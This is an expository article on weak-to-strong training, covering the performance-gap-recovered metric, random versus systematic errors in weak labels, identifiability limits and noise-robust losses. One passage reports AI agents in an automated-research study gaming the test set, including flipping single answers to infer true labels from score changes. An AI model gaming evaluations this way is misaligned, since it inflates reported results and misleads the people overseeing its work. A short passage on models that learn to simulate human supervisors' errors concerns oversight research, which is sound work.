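# Noise-handling and debiasing methods in weak-to-strong training

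## Weak-to-strong training and how its gains are measured

Weak-to-strong training is a machine-learning procedure in which a capable model (the strong student) learns a task from labels that a less capable model (the weak supervisor) has produced. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the procedure at OpenAI as a stand-in for the problem of training AI systems whose work people can no longer check, which nobody can yet study directly. Human supervisors in that position would sometimes give wrong answers, and the system would learn from those answers too. With a small model in the human's place, the experiment is easy to repeat, and the experimenter can compare the result with the true answers afterwards.

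The student is usually more accurate than its supervisor but less accurate than it would have been if trained on correct labels. Machine learning has many older methods for training on wrong or biased labels, and these might close the remaining gap.

### The three steps

The models in these experiments are mostly language models that have already gone through pretraining, in which a network learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Fine-tuning continues the training briefly on examples of a single task, each with a label, which is the answer the model should give. Burns and colleagues proceed as follows:

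1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on true labels. This model is the weak supervisor. Its predictions on examples outside its own training set are the weak labels.
2. Fine-tune a large pretrained model on the weak labels. This model is the strong student.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on true labels. Its performance is the strong ceiling, a reference for what the large model can do with correct supervision.

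The supervisor has to label examples it did not train on, because a model tends to reproduce its training answers, so its labels for those examples would contain too few errors. Burns and colleagues therefore split each language dataset in half, keeping questions about the same passage together. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that repeated the experiment with openly available models, used four sets of data: true labels to train the supervisor, weak labels to train the student, more weak labels to decide when to stop training, and true labels for the final test.

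Training adjusts a model so as to lower a loss, a number that measures how far its predictions lie from the labels. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy. For a yes-or-no task, let $q$ be the label and $p$ the probability that the student assigns to "yes". Then

$$L = -\,[\,q \log p + (1-q)\log(1-p)\,].$$

A hard label is just a class, so $q$ is 1 or 0. If $q=1$, the loss is 0.11 for a student that assigns 0.9 to "yes" and 2.30 for a student that assigns 0.1, so confidently contradicting a label produces a large loss. A soft label is the supervisor's probability, for example 0.7, and the loss is lowest when the student also assigns 0.7 to "yes". Burns and colleagues used soft labels for language tasks and hard labels for chess moves.

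Naive fine-tuning trains the student on all the weak labels with ordinary cross-entropy and no correction for errors. A student that minimised this loss on every possible input would copy the supervisor exactly, including its mistakes, and Burns and colleagues expect this outcome if the training data were unlimited. In practice, the data are limited and the training is short. The student also starts with much relevant knowledge, so the labels may only need to indicate which task to perform. In EleutherAI's Bayesian description of this idea, the data favour the supervisor's flawed rule, but the pretrained student starts with a stronger prior on the correct one.

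### Performance gap recovered

Most studies score the student by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}.$$

A PGR of 0 means that the student performs as well as its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that it matches the ceiling model. Suppose the supervisor is right on 70% of test examples, the ceiling model on 90% and the student on 78%. The student has gained 8 of a possible 20 points, so its PGR is 0.40. A training method that raises the student's accuracy by another two points raises its PGR by 0.10.

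If the ceiling is only 74%, the possible gain is four points, and one point of sampling error in the student's accuracy moves the PGR by 0.25. An error of that size is ordinary, since an accuracy near 77% has a standard error of one point on a test set of about 1,700 examples. Errors in the other two accuracies add further error to the PGR because both enter the denominator.

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models, which predict which of two responses a person would prefer, using a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to supervise one with 8 billion. Naive fine-tuning gained 1.71 points over the supervisor on the preference dataset HelpSteer3 and 1.74 points on UltraFeedback, another preference dataset. The PGRs were 0.32 and 0.73, because the gap was 5.31 points on HelpSteer3 and 2.37 on UltraFeedback.

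With models from the Qwen3 family and Anthropic's helpfulness data, the supervisor scored 71.05% and the ceiling 71.31%, a gap of only 0.26 points. One student gained 1.72 points, about the same as in the Llama experiments, and dividing by this small gap gave a PGR of 6.61. Across three training runs with different random seeds, the standard deviations of the supervisor and the ceiling were 0.65 and 0.72 points, more than twice the gap between them, so it is doubtful that the ceiling model was better than the supervisor. Le and colleagues acknowledge the weakness of the ratio and also report the gains in points.

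Other researchers have had the same problem. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats PGR as invalid wherever the supervisor outperforms the ceiling and leaves those entries blank. EleutherAI dropped four datasets on which all its models scored almost perfectly. In *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024), the differences in PGR between weak supervisors were uninformative.

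Studies also use different performance measures to compute PGR. Burns and colleagues mostly use accuracy. EleutherAI uses the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The theoretical paper *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) uses excess risk, which is the expected error beyond the lowest achievable. No fixed formula converts a PGR based on one of these measures into a PGR based on another.

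PGR also counts knowledge that the student had before training on weak labels. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) tested models on five question-answering datasets. In one experiment, the supervisor scored 43.1% and the 13-billion-parameter student scored 73.8% without fine-tuning. Naive fine-tuning raised the student's score to 74.7%, against a ceiling of 81.2%. The standard formula gives a PGR of 0.83, but the student would have had a PGR of 0.81 without fine-tuning. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead report "recovery", which uses the student's score before fine-tuning as the baseline, and naive fine-tuning recovered 12%. Burns and colleagues found that in chess, some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same models without fine-tuning.

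A student can score higher than the ceiling model. On one of Le and colleagues' safety datasets, the naive student reached 90.83% and the ceiling model 89.28%, although *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) treats the ceiling as the upper bound for a student with weak labels only. The ceiling model is fine-tuned on a finite set of labels, and human preference labels probably contain errors. A technique may also improve any model, whatever its labels. When Burns and colleagues gave their reward-modelling students extra training on the text of the responses, they gave the ceiling models the same training and computed PGR against the higher ceiling. With the original ceiling, they would have counted a general improvement as better use of weak labels.

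A PGR of 0.5 in one study and 0.3 in another therefore does not show which method is better. It is safer to compare a method with naive fine-tuning that uses the same supervisor, student and test set. The difference in PGR is then the difference in the two students' accuracy divided by the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and the strong ceiling's, so a reader who knows that gap can convert the difference back into percentage points.

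### What naive fine-tuning already achieves

Burns and colleagues ran their 2023 experiments on models from the GPT-4 family, whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. Across 22 language tasks, including science questions, sentiment and ethical judgement, naive fine-tuning recovered a median of more than 0.20 of the gap (PGR) even with very weak supervisors, and often more than 0.50 for the largest students. Results varied widely between datasets.

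On chess puzzles, where the model must find the best next move, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 0.40 when supervisor and student were close in size. Larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap on chess, the reverse of the trend on language tasks. Reward modelling with ChatGPT's preference data gave the poorest results, with PGR usually about 0.10 and almost never above 0.20.

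Low baselines were still common in 2026. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise one with 4 billion. Most of their baselines, including naive fine-tuning, reached a PGR of about 0.2. On chat preferences, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of at most 0.23. Some of the test data came from different datasets than the training data, which makes the task harder than an ordinary held-out test.

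In the two other 2026 studies, the naive baseline's PGR is either much higher or negative. The table gives their accuracies in per cent and the PGR calculated with the standard formula.

| Study and task | Student | Supervisor | Naive student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues, HelpSteer3 | Llama 8B | 74.0 | 75.7 | 79.3 | 0.32 |
| Le and colleagues, Anthropic Helpful | Llama 8B | 69.5 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 0.99 |
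| Le and colleagues, UltraFeedback | Llama 8B | 74.9 | 76.7 | 77.3 | 0.73 |
| Le and colleagues, HelpSteer3 | Qwen3 8B | 75.7 | 72.7 | 79.2 | −0.88 |
| Uzunoğlu and colleagues, question answering | Qwen3 14B | 52.6 | 86.0 | 87.0 | 0.97 |
| Uzunoğlu and colleagues, question answering | OLMo2 13B | 43.1 | 74.7 | 81.2 | 0.83 |

Uzunoğlu and colleagues used supervisors that were not fine-tuned on true labels, so the supervisors' accuracy is low and the gap between them and the student's ceiling is wide. The 14-billion-parameter student still finished one point below its ceiling, so a method for handling label errors could have added little. The Qwen3 student on HelpSteer3 finished three points below its supervisor, which left such a method a lot of room to improve the result.

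### Choosing settings without true labels

Every training method has settings to choose, such as the learning rate, the number of training steps, the weight of an extra term in the loss, or the share of labels to discard. Researchers ordinarily try several values and keep the one that scores best on examples with true labels. Weak-to-strong researchers can't validly do this, because their experiments simulate a situation in which nobody has true labels for the task.

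Breaking the rule can give a large advantage. Burns and colleagues used accuracy on true test labels to choose when to stop naive training, which they say does not count as a method. This raised PGR by about 0.05 on reward modelling, where naive fine-tuning reaches a PGR of only about 0.10. On language tasks, it raised PGR by about 0.10 compared with stopping according to weak labels.

Less direct breaches are hard to avoid, because researchers look at test scores while they develop a method. Burns and colleagues say they did so many times, and as a safeguard they kept their largest model and about half the language tasks out of development. Wen and colleagues let a team of AI agents search for better methods and submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which in effect turned the test set into a validation set. Some agents trained with many random seeds and kept the best-scoring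 one, while others changed one answer at a time and inferred the true label from the change in score.

The rule has a drawback that no method can remove entirely, as Li and Cai (2026) show mathematically in *Accuracy Is Not Value* for linear students and squared error. They construct two situations with the same inputs, weak labels and trained students, which differ only in the unknown true labels. In one, the student's error is 1 unit higher than its supervisor's, and in the other it is 3 units lower. A procedure without true labels cannot tell these situations apart, so in at least one of them it will be wrong at least half the time about whether training helped. The same obstacle applies to choosing between supervisors. A limited number of clean labels (labels known to be correct) can settle both questions.

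Some methods assume a few clean labels. Naive fine-tuning is too easy a comparison for these methods, because the clean labels could also be used to fine-tune the strong model directly. *Discrepancies are Virtue* proposes a second measure for this case, which is the excess risk of a strong model trained only on the available true labels divided by that of the weak-to-strong student. A ratio below 1 means that training on the true labels alone gave the better model.

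### Why methods for noisy labels seem to fit

A strong student trains on labels that include unmarked errors. Researchers on noisy labels have studied this problem for years, usually with human annotators' mistakes or deliberately inserted errors. Burns and colleagues therefore describe weak-to-strong training as a special type of weakly supervised learning, the field that deals with unreliable labels. They also call it a particularly difficult debiasing problem, because the supervisor's limits bias the labels in a way nobody has specified in advance.

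There is also direct evidence that naive students pick up their supervisors' errors. Burns and colleagues measured how often student and supervisor gave the same answer on test examples, and this agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. If a student agreed with its supervisor only where the supervisor was right, agreement could not exceed the supervisor's accuracy, so some of the agreement in those cases must consist of shared mistakes.

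Even so, the methods have often produced only small gains. A common explanation is that many of them work best when errors are random, meaning that nothing in the input predicts them, but a weak supervisor's errors may be systematic, following patterns that the student can learn along with the task. If so, a method that relies on the student finding wrong labels hard to fit will fail on these systematic errors, which matter most.

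The shortfall has other possible explanations. After several modifications brought no consistent improvement, EleutherAI suggested that naive training may already draw out nearly everything the strong model knows about such tasks, leaving little to recover. The methods may also need settings that nobody can choose well without true labels, or the performance gap may be so narrow that noise in the PGR hides a real gain. The question is therefore how much each method adds to naive fine-tuning, and whether the supervisor's systematic errors explain the shortfall better than these alternatives do.

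## Random and systematic errors in weak labels

A weak supervisor that mislabels 30% of examples may do its student almost no harm, or it may hold the student at 70% accuracy or lower, depending on which examples it mislabels. Researchers who study noisy labels therefore classify errors by what the probability of a wrong label depends on. In *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, Im and Grigas (2023) write $\rho_y(x)$ for the probability that an example with input $x$ and true label $y$ receives the opposite label.

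Under uniform noise, the chance of error $\rho$ is the same for every example. Under class-dependent noise, it depends only on the true class. For instance, a supervisor biased toward "yes" mislabels a larger share of the true "no" examples than of the true "yes" examples. Under instance-dependent noise, the chance of error also varies with the input, so a blurred photograph is more likely to be mislabeled than a sharp one. Systematic errors are the learnable part of instance-dependent noise.

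In every row of the table below, 30% of the labels on a balanced yes-or-no task are wrong. The last column gives the true accuracy of the classifier that agrees with the labels most often. These accuracies hold when data is unlimited, every question has a definite answer and the model is flexible enough to learn any of the patterns.

| Where the wrong labels fall | Kind of noise | Accuracy of the best fit to the labels |
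|---|---|---|
| 30% of all examples, at random | uniform | 100% |
| 55% of true "no" examples and 5% of true "yes" examples, at random | class-dependent | 50% |
| 15% of the easier inputs (two-fifths of the data) and 40% of the others, at random | instance-dependent | 100% |
| All of the longest 30% of prompts | instance-dependent | 70% |
| 60% of the longer half of the prompts, at random | instance-dependent | 50% |

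### Why random errors average out

Suppose that a supervisor errs at random 30% of the time, and that eleven training questions are so similar that the student has to answer them all alike. The majority of the eleven labels will be wrong about 8% of the time. With 101 such questions, the majority will be wrong less than 0.01% of the time. Labels that are only 70% accurate can therefore produce a nearly perfect classifier if there are enough of them.

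Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives the general argument, which goes back to work by Angluin and Laird in 1988. Let $\eta$ be the share of labels that random noise flips, and let $R$ be a classifier's true error rate. The classifier disagrees with a label in two cases: when it is wrong and the label is right, and when it is right and the label is wrong. The total rate of disagreement is

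$$(1-\eta)R + \eta(1-R) = \eta + (1-2\eta)R.$$

With $\eta = 0.3$, a perfect classifier disagrees with 30% of the labels, and a classifier with a true error rate of 10% disagrees with 34%. As long as $\eta$ is below one half, the more accurate classifier always has the lower expected disagreement, so a student that minimizes its expected disagreement with the labels also minimizes its true error.

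The noise has shrunk the difference between the two classifiers from 10 points to 4, so detecting it takes more examples. Diochnos proves a guarantee in which the required number of examples is proportional to $1/(1-2\eta)^2$. This factor is 6.25 when 30% of labels are wrong and 100 when 45% are wrong.

### When the wrong labels cluster

If the wrong labels are exactly those on the longest 30% of prompts, averaging does not help. A student that answers short prompts correctly and long prompts incorrectly agrees with every label, while a fully correct student disagrees with 30% of them. More data therefore only strengthens the evidence for the incorrect rule. The student that best fits the labels reproduces every error, so its PGR is 0.

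Errors that depend on the input don't always cause this failure. In the table's third row, the supervisor is much less reliable on harder inputs but still labels most of them correctly, so the best fit to the labels is also the best fit to the truth. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves that purely instance-dependent noise leaves the best possible classifier unchanged, provided that every input's label is more likely to be right than wrong.

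When most labels in a region are wrong, the student can do worse than its supervisor. In the last row, 60% of the labels on longer prompts are wrong. The best fit follows the majority and gets all the longer prompts wrong, so its accuracy is 50%, although the labels are 70% accurate. Diochnos constructs a similar case with an adversary who chooses which labels to flip. The adversary can reverse the student's answers across a region by flipping only slightly more than half of the labels there, so flipping just over 5% of all labels can give the student an error rate of 10%.

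An adversary with less control over which examples are mislabeled does much less damage. Diochnos also considers an adversary who can choose any label, but only for examples selected at random, each with probability below one half. Learning in this case is no harder than with random flips. The damage depends on whether errors can be concentrated in one part of the data, which can happen with a weak supervisor even without hostile intent.

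The class-dependent row fails for a different reason. The weak label is "yes" on 95% of the true "yes" examples and 55% of the true "no" examples, so the best fit answers "yes" to everything. A simple remedy is to raise the cutoff. The student could separate the classes perfectly by answering "yes" only where it predicts that more than, say, 75% of labels are "yes". It still ranks the examples correctly, so its AUC, which measures ranking, would be perfect. To place the cutoff correctly, however, researchers have to know or estimate how often each class is mislabeled as the other, and they record these rates in a transition matrix.

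### What kind of errors a weak supervisor makes

Burns and colleagues describe their supervisors' errors as instance-dependent and much harder to address than uniform noise. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, think even this description fits poorly. In a noise model, a chance process corrupts the true label. But a trained model that always gives its most probable answer labels the same input the same way every time, so the chance of a wrong label for any particular input is either 0 or 1.

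The usual guarantees for single inputs require every label to be more likely right than wrong, so they do not apply when the supervisor is more likely to be wrong on some inputs. Asking the supervisor again does not help either. If it samples its answers, the majority of many samples is its most probable answer, which may be wrong.

A student treats many inputs alike, and the effect of wrong labels depends on their share among those inputs. Suppose that a supervisor errs whenever a passage contains one of a few hundred rare words. The errors look scattered to a student that has not discovered this pattern, and they average out as random errors do, but a student that has discovered it can reproduce every one of them. The same labels can thus contain random errors for one student and systematic errors for another, which is why Burns and colleagues say that error structure must be judged relative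 to the particular strong model.

Weak supervisors probably give mostly wrong labels in some parts of the domain. Diochnos notes that labels from a previously trained model can be biased in parts of the domain and wrong there more than half the time. A small model that lacks a concept is likely to fail on most of the questions that depend on it.

### The identifiability argument

If a supervisor is wrong throughout some region, a cleverer training method might be expected to notice. There is a simple argument that no method can do so from the inputs and weak labels alone:

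1. The training procedure receives only inputs and weak labels.
2. In world A, all the labels are right. In world B, the inputs and labels are the same, but the true answers on long prompts are the opposite of the labels.
3. Both worlds produce exactly the same data, however much of it the procedure collects.
4. Given the same data, the procedure trains the same student, apart from random choices that have the same probabilities in both worlds.
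5. Any answer to a long prompt that is right in world A is wrong in world B.

If long prompts make up 30% of the test, the student's errors on them, measured as a share of the whole test, add up to 30 percentage points across the two worlds. The student's error rate on the test must therefore be at least 15% in one of the worlds.

Even if we rule out world A because weak supervisors are known to make mistakes, knowing the supervisor's exact accuracy does not fix the procedure. World C is like world B, except that the labels are wrong on the shortest 30% of prompts. The supervisor is 70% accurate in both. Any answer the student gives to a long or short prompt is right in one world and wrong in the other, so its error rates in the two worlds add up to at least 60 points. It must therefore be wrong at least 30% of the time in one of them, which is no better than its supervisor.

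The steps of the argument are hard to dispute, but its conclusion applies only to a procedure that must succeed in every possible world. A procedure can do well in world B if something makes it favour world B. That preference has to come from outside the weak labels, and could come from clean labels, a correct assumption about the supervisor's errors, or knowledge from pretraining.

Im and Grigas prove a general version for noise that depends on both the input and the class. Without clean labels or strong assumptions, every procedure has a worst-case error proportional to the average noise rate, however much data it uses. They also prove that plain training on the noisy labels achieves this limit up to a constant factor. A more elaborate method can therefore improve greatly on naive fine-tuning only if its assumptions hold for the given supervisor.

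*Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) points out that even when errors depend only on the class, different noise rates and different true distributions can produce identical data, so the labels alone may not determine the truth. In the class-dependent example above, the supervisor answers "yes" for 95% of one group of inputs and 55% of another. It may be mislabelling more than half of the true "no" examples. Or the labels may all be right and the questions in the second group may be ambiguous, with "yes" the right answer slightly more often than not. The best answer for the second group is "no" in the first case and "yes" in the second. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) studies the same problem with the overall frequency of each class held fixed.

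Several labels for each example can help if there are enough of them and they are drawn separately. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) finds that, with $C$ classes, at least $2C-1$ noisy labels per example are necessary for identifiability, so a yes-or-no task needs at least three. This result assumes the labels are separate draws, so three copies of one supervisor's answer do not qualify. The paper proposes borrowing labels from each example's nearest neighbours, which adds the outside information that similar inputs usually have the same true label.

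### Finite data and the student's preferences

Students often outperform their supervisors, so something must favour the correct answers over the supervisors' errors. The usual explanation, which EleutherAI describes in Bayesian terms, is that pretraining gives the student a preference that limited data do not overturn.

A simple Bayesian example shows how enough labels can overcome such a preference. Suppose the student considers two explanations of the labels: either they are the true answers with 30% random errors, or they follow the supervisor's rule exactly. The supervisor's rule assigns probability 1 to every label. The random-error explanation assigns probability 0.7 to each correct label and 0.3 to each wrong one, so it loses an average of 0.88 bits per label. If pretraining has made the true answers $2^{1000}$ times more probable at the outset, about 1,100 labels will cancel that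 advantage, after which the student favours the supervisor's rule.

Fine-tuning a neural network is not exact Bayesian inference, but the calculation illustrates two general points. A preference for the truth delays imitation but does not prevent it. Giving each weak label less weight only lengthens the delay, unless the weights shrink so quickly that all the labels together can never outweigh the preference.

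The calculation also assumes that the student can represent the supervisor's exact rule, which may not be true even of a larger model. The supervisor's mistakes come from its own training history, and a student may have to be far larger than the supervisor to reproduce them in detail. A student that can't represent the rule has to treat some of the errors as noise, which helps protect it from learning them. This protection should weaken as the gap between the models grows and the number of weak labels increases.

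Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, derive exact results for linear regression on how the number of weak labels affects the student. Their student has the same capacity as its supervisor, trains to full convergence and has no inductive bias from pretraining, yet it can outperform the supervisor when the number of labels is in an intermediate range. With $m$ labels, the student can only fit patterns in an $m$-dimensional space, which may be too small to hold all of the supervisor's errors. If $m$ is too small, the student misses most of the signal, but as $m$ grows it also learns more of the errors. In some settings, the student outperforms the supervisor in two separate ranges of $m$.

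When the student also has more features than its supervisor, whichever is scarcer, labels or features, determines how much of the supervisor's error is filtered out. If labels are scarcer, adding more eventually eliminates the student's advantage. The theory covers only linear models, but Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a large study of language-model distillation by Busbridge and colleagues (2025), in which too many teacher-labelled examples also drove the student's advantage towards zero.

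### Pseudolabel correction and expansion

Lang and colleagues attribute the student's advantage to the structure of the data. They call it pseudolabel correction when a student is more accurate than the labels it trained on. Their theory relies on neighbourhoods of similar inputs, such as all fluent paraphrases of a sentence, and assumes that the student usually gives neighbours the same answer.

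Suppose an example with a wrong label has three neighbours with correct labels, and the student must give all four the same answer. The correct answer matches three of the four labels, so the student fits the labels best by giving that answer. It therefore corrects the error without any information about which label was wrong.

The expansion condition requires enough of these connections across the whole dataset. Within one true class, let $G$ be the examples with right labels and $B$ those with wrong labels. Take any set $U$ of examples in $G$ that some possible student would answer both correctly and consistently with their neighbours. If $U$ makes up more than a fraction $q$ of $G$, its neighbours $N(U)$ must satisfy

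$$P(N(U)\mid B) > c\,P(U\mid G).$$

For example, if $c = 0.8$ and a student is right and consistent on half of $G$, then at least 40% of the examples in $B$ are neighbours of that half. Because the student is consistent, it also answers those wrongly labelled neighbours correctly.

From this, Lang and colleagues derive an upper limit on the student's true error. Without expansion, the limit is the student's disagreement with the weak labels plus the supervisor's error rate. Expansion reduces how much the supervisor's error rate contributes, so the limit can fall below that rate.

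The condition depends on the student as well as the data. Lang and colleagues prove that it cannot hold if some student in the class being considered matches the weak labels exactly. Their example is a crude supervisor that labels a film review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that only counts words can reproduce these labels perfectly by putting large weights on those two words and ignoring the rest. A student that works from a pretrained representation of the whole text cannot copy the rule as easily, and it can do better than its supervisor.

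Lang and colleagues tested the theory on IMDb film reviews with a similar supervisor, using paraphrases as neighbours. On negative reviews, the estimated expansion $c$ was 0.85, and the theory's upper bound on the student's error was 5%. The supervisor was wrong 11% of the time, and the student 4% of the time in the worst of five training runs. On positive reviews, the estimated expansion was only 0.50 and the bound was 37%. The supervisor was wrong 33% of the time and the student 35%, so there was no correction. The theory distinguished the two cases, but both come from a single dataset, and the expansion estimates rely on a heuristic search.

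Expansion is compatible with the identifiability argument because it supplies the missing outside information, namely that neighbouring examples share a true label and that mislabelled examples have enough correctly labelled neighbours. The second condition is doubtful when a supervisor is wrong on all long prompts, because most paraphrases of a long prompt are also long and so are mislabelled. A student could still correct the error if it recognised a long prompt and a short one as the same question.

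### Experiments with artificial errors

Burns and colleagues tested the effect of error structure by controlling the errors in the weak labels. In one set of experiments, they trained linear classifiers as supervisors and student on a GPT-4-family model's internal features for SciQ, a dataset of science questions. The supervisors used only the first $k$ features and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce any supervisor exactly. They trained the supervisors on 10,000 examples, then used the supervisors to label another 13,000.

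With these perfectly reproducible errors, the student was hardly more accurate than its supervisor. It agreed with the supervisor much more often than the supervisor was right, so it had learned many of the errors. Burns and colleagues then replaced the supervisor's labels with true labels, some of which they flipped at random to keep the accuracy the same. The student became substantially more accurate than these labels.

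In a third version, Burns and colleagues combined both kinds of error by randomly flipping some of the labels from a supervisor that used 300 features. The student reached about the accuracy the supervisor's labels had before the flips. It had averaged out the random flips and kept the systematic errors, as the theory predicts.

They also ran a broader comparison on their language tasks, with six sets of labels for each dataset. Every set had the same accuracy, but the wrong labels fell in different places:

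- the examples that a real weak supervisor got wrong
- a random selection
- the longest prompts
- the shortest prompts
- the examples on which the strong ceiling model was least confident
- the examples on which the ceiling model was most confidently correct

PGR varied widely between these sets of labels, although they were equally accurate. The students learned the errors on long prompts much faster than a real supervisor's errors, and they did not learn the random errors. Burns and colleagues caution that it is easy to choose errors that give good results, and that random errors are a poor model of the mistakes people would make.

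In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues made imitation trivial. They added a sentence to every prompt stating the weak supervisor's answer and asking what the student thought, so the student could fit the labels by repeating that answer. Average PGR for naive fine-tuning fell to 0.002, from about 0.2 on the original tasks. With their confidence loss, an extra term that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, average PGR was 0.046, down from about 0.8. The spread around 0.046 was 0.108, because the confidence loss helped noticeably on several tasks and did very little on most.

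These experiments are strong evidence that systematic errors can eliminate the gain from weak-to-strong training, because the structure of the labels changed while their accuracy stayed the same. They are weaker evidence about real supervisors. If the student could reproduce a real supervisor's errors as easily as a sentence in the prompt, the PGRs on the original tasks would not have been so much higher. Real supervisors' errors therefore seem to be neither random nor perfectly reproducible, and how reproducible they are probably differs between tasks.

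### Larger students copy fewer errors

Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with their supervisors less often than smaller students did, and that the decline was steepest on examples the supervisor got wrong. The trend was the same when they measured agreement by cross-entropy instead of matching answers. If strong students simply learned whatever pattern was in the labels, larger students should copy more errors, because they have more capacity to fit them. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when fine-tuning data are limited.

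This is evidence against the simplest version of the systematic-error explanation, in which a supervisor's mistakes form an easy pattern that any capable student picks up. However, the measurement doesn't distinguish copied errors from independent ones. On a yes-or-no task, a student that answers wrongly will agree with a wrong supervisor whether it learned the supervisor's error or made the same mistake independently because the question is hard. A ceiling model, which never sees the weak labels, would also make some of the same errors independently. Larger models make fewer mistakes of their own, so part of the decline may reflect greater ability rather than less copying. Comparing each student with the ceiling model of the same size on the examples the supervisor got wrong would separate the two effects.

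Burns and colleagues also warn that the result may not carry over to human supervisors. Learning how a particular small model behaves was of little use to their student models. A future model will have been trained on an enormous amount of human writing and will probably have a detailed representation of what people believe, including where they go wrong. Predicting a human supervisor's answer could then be as easy as predicting the true one. Alignment researchers call a model that has learned to do this a human simulator. The experiment that put the supervisor's answer in the prompt shows how poor the results could be, although imitation was easier there than it is likely to be with any real supervisor.

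### Supervisor accuracy and inherited error

If students filter out some errors and copy others, the most accurate supervisor is not always the best one to learn from. Li and Cai work this out for their linear students, which can represent some patterns and not others. Let $E_{\text{in}}$ be the part of the supervisor's squared error that lies in patterns the student can represent, $E_{\text{out}}$ the remainder, and $A$ the error that the student would have after training on true labels. In the simplest case,

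$$\text{supervisor's error} = E_{\text{in}} + E_{\text{out}}, \qquad \text{student's error} = A + E_{\text{in}}.$$

The student improves on its supervisor by $E_{\text{out}} - A$. It inherits all of $E_{\text{in}}$ and none of $E_{\text{out}}$, so a supervisor with a large error that the student cannot represent may be more useful than one with a small error that it can. In one of Li and Cai's examples, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in each of two situations. The student's error is 3 when it cannot represent the larger part of their error and 6 when it can.

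Li and Cai also simulated groups of supervisors and ranked the supervisors by accuracy and by value to the student. The rank correlation was 0.70 when the supervisors' errors had no particular direction and 0.34 when the errors were structured. They leave open how much the two rankings differ for real supervisors.

Calculating $E_{\text{in}}$ requires knowing the truth, so the identifiability argument applies here too. Li and Cai show how many clean labels are needed to overcome this problem. With $k$ supervisors, the number needed to choose their weights depends on at most $k-1$ unknown quantities and does not grow with the size of the student's representation. The number needed to decide whether a given supervisor will help at all grows with the inverse square of the decision's margin, so halving the margin takes four times as many clean labels.

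*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds a similar division in high-dimensional linear regression. The supervisor's error passes in full to the student for patterns the student has learned, but is heavily damped for patterns it has not learned, which is how a student can outperform its supervisor. The paper also finds that this damping cannot repair the loss that occurs when the supervisor's features miss part of the true signal. The supervisor's labels then contain no information about that part, and a student that fits them loses information it could otherwise have used.

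## Loss functions designed to resist wrong labels

Students trained by naive fine-tuning average out their supervisor's random errors but inherit some of its systematic ones. A method has to reduce those inherited errors to improve on naive fine-tuning. The smallest change that might do this is to replace cross-entropy with another loss, without changing the labels, the student or the rest of the training.

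### Why cross-entropy is sensitive to wrong labels

Let $p$ be the probability that the student gives to the labelled class. With a hard label, cross-entropy is $-\log p$ and its slope is $-1/p$, which has size 10 when $p$ is 0.1 and about 1.1 when $p$ is 0.9. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, describe this as an implicit weighting that gives the most weight to examples whose labels the model contradicts. These are the examples the model still has to learn if the labels are clean, but many of them are mislabelled if the labels are noisy.

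With unlimited data, this weighting would do less harm than it seems to. Cross-entropy is a strictly proper loss, so the prediction that minimises it is the distribution the labels are drawn from. As *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (2021) points out, a model trained on noisy labels therefore converges on the noisy distribution. If 30% of yes-or-no labels are flipped at random, the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.7 on every question, so it is underconfident but its most probable answer is always correct. With finite data, however, a large network can memorise individual labels, including random ones.

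### The symmetry condition

Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, looked for losses that random errors cannot mislead. Their condition is that, for any prediction $f(x)$, the losses for all $k$ possible labels add up to the same constant:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} L(f(x), i) = C.$$

Mean absolute error (MAE) satisfies this condition. For classification, it equals $1-p$ up to a constant factor, where $p$ is the probability the student gives to the label. The probabilities of the $k$ possible labels add up to 1, so their losses always add up to $k-1$. Cross-entropy does not satisfy the condition, because the sum of its losses depends on the student's answer. On a yes-or-no question, the two possible losses add up to 1.39 for a student that answers 0.5 and to 4.62 for one that answers 0.99, so random label flips penalise confidence.

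To see why symmetry helps, take a yes-or-no task in which each label is wrong with probability $\eta$. If the student's loss against the true label is $\ell$, its loss against the opposite label is $C-\ell$. The expected loss on the noisy label is

$$(1-\eta)\,\ell + \eta\,(C-\ell) = \eta C + (1-2\eta)\,\ell.$$

This has the same form as the earlier formula for disagreement with noisy labels, so noise below 50% again does not change which student is best. With $k$ classes and errors spread evenly over the wrong classes, the limit is $(k-1)/k$, or 90% for ten classes.

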